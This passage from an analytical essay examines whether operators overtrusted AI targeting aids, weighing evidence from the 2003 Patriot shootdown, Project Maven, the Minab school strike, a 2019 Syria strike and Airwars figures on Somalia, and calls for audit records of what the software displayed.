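
The evidence for overtrust is therefore much better here than in the *Vincennes* case, but overtrust was one of several causes. Hawley's later account, published by CNAS (2017), describes a mix of human and machine failures. A working transponder or a reliable link to other radars might have saved the Tornado even with the same trusting crew. More scepticism might have saved it too, but a more sceptical crew could also fail to fire at a real missile, and commanders in 2003 feared that missiles would carry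 chemical warheads.

The board recommended giving operators more control over major actions and changing the displays, software and training to support this. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and a proper repair of the transponder system. According to Hawley, it asked for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Without the other changes, crews given more control would have had little basis for overruling the software.

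### Maven and the 20-person targeting cell

The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines these detections with other data and helps staff move from finding a possible target to choosing how to strike it. It is now widely used across US commands, according to *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. NATO has its own version, which received full security approval in about a year. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports an official's estimate that Maven has replaced six to ten older data-analysis systems.

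The best-known claim for the system comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco of the same Georgetown centre reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that employed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But the corps developed its methods largely in exercises, while the earlier cell worked through a real invasion with older communications and less data. A fair comparison would give both groups the same targets and count everyone whose work the 20 people relied on, such as the analysts who prepared the intelligence and the contractors who maintained the software.

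Even if the figure is right, it measures only output per person. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. Shared among 20 people, that would be 50 each, or one every 72 seconds with no time for anything else. At that pace people would probably rely on the software, but this is inferred from an average, and they might spend five seconds on easy cases and ten minutes on hard ones. Like the speed figures from the DASH trials, the total doesn't show how many bad recommendations the staff caught.

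### The war with Iran and the Minab school

US forces used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The *Washington Post* reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping his forces sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions about what to strike.

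Cooper addressed who had authority, but critics question whether the people who approve strikes have the time and information to refuse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a hearing held that September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, who studies the governance of AI in Ukraine, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

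Both points are reasonable, and the Patriot case shows that operators can have formal authority to decide and still approve recommendations almost automatically. But the witnesses were describing a risk, and their testimony does not establish how carefully operators checked Maven's suggestions in Iran.

The dispute has centred on a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Iranian officials said more than 160 people died, many of them children. In March the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, and officers had apparently prepared the target from outdated intelligence. Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than the new technology.

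That explanation does not fully separate the two. A record that still lists a school as part of a base will produce a bad target however good the ranking software is, and staff using the same record with paper maps might have chosen the same building. Maven would have contributed to the error if it presented the old record as current, or if the pace it made possible led people to skip a check that would have revealed the school. It would not have contributed if staff chose the target without it, or chose it before the war with ample time to check.

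To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need to know when the target entered the system, what Maven displayed about it, who reviewed it and for how long. None of this can be determined from the reported cause of the error. The public evidence is therefore not enough to establish or rule out automation bias at Minab.

### A detection in Syria

One older strike comes closer to showing what a commander did after the software produced a result. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the strike and draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, when Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

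A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

In this account the attack followed the detection, so the software probably influenced the decision. But the detection was correct, since there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to conclude that the people in it were a threat. The commander may have drawn that conclusion alone, with soldiers on the ground 300 metres away. An accurate aid can thus contribute to a wrongful strike by drawing attention to something nobody would otherwise have had to judge, and a test of its detection accuracy would not reveal the problem.

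Shabibi's account does not show how much the commander trusted the software, or whether he would have acted differently if a human observer had spotted the vehicle. Maven played a part in the attack, but without that comparison one cannot say that misplaced confidence in Maven caused it.

### What the Somalia figures can show

The same analysis, also published in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Its figures come from Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

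| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, and the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, some 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher average per strike.

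The rise in the toll per strike is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk in each strike had not changed, a gap of roughly that size would appear by chance about one time in four. A few strikes with many victims can also change the average a lot. The increase in the number of strikes is too large to be chance, so it most needs explaining.

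Maven may be part of the explanation, because the military wanted it to find more targets and speed up strikes. But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let less senior officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, even without Maven.

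Comparing the two years before with the two years after cannot separate these causes, because it combines the effects of everything that changed between the two periods. Monthly figures would help a little. If strikes began to rise when the rules changed, months before Maven was in use, Maven could not have caused the early part of the rise. The best evidence would come from comparing similar strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept acknowledges that this makes AI's role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish across many cases.

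The software's early accuracy does not settle the matter either. According to Manson, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions. But developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so the models may have worked better there. The effect of poor accuracy would also depend on how operators responded. If crews knew that most detections were wrong, they might have ignored them, and the software would then have done little harm or good.

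Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. This suggests the military tolerated more risk there, which could explain both why it tried out new software in Somalia and why more civilians died. If so, software use and civilian deaths would rise together even if the software had no effect on the deaths.

Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny notes that the article includes no response from the Pentagon. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is easier to defend than the headlines' suggestion that Maven increased harm. Palantir's claim needs the same kind of evidence. If deaths had fallen after December 2017, the company could not have credited its software from the count alone, because stricter rules or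 fewer strikes could have caused the drop.

At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. The *Vincennes* investigators could compare the crew's beliefs with the ship's data because Aegis had recorded it. A similar audit of Maven would need a record, for each strike, of what the software displayed, what else the operator consulted, how long the review took and which suggestions the operator turned down.
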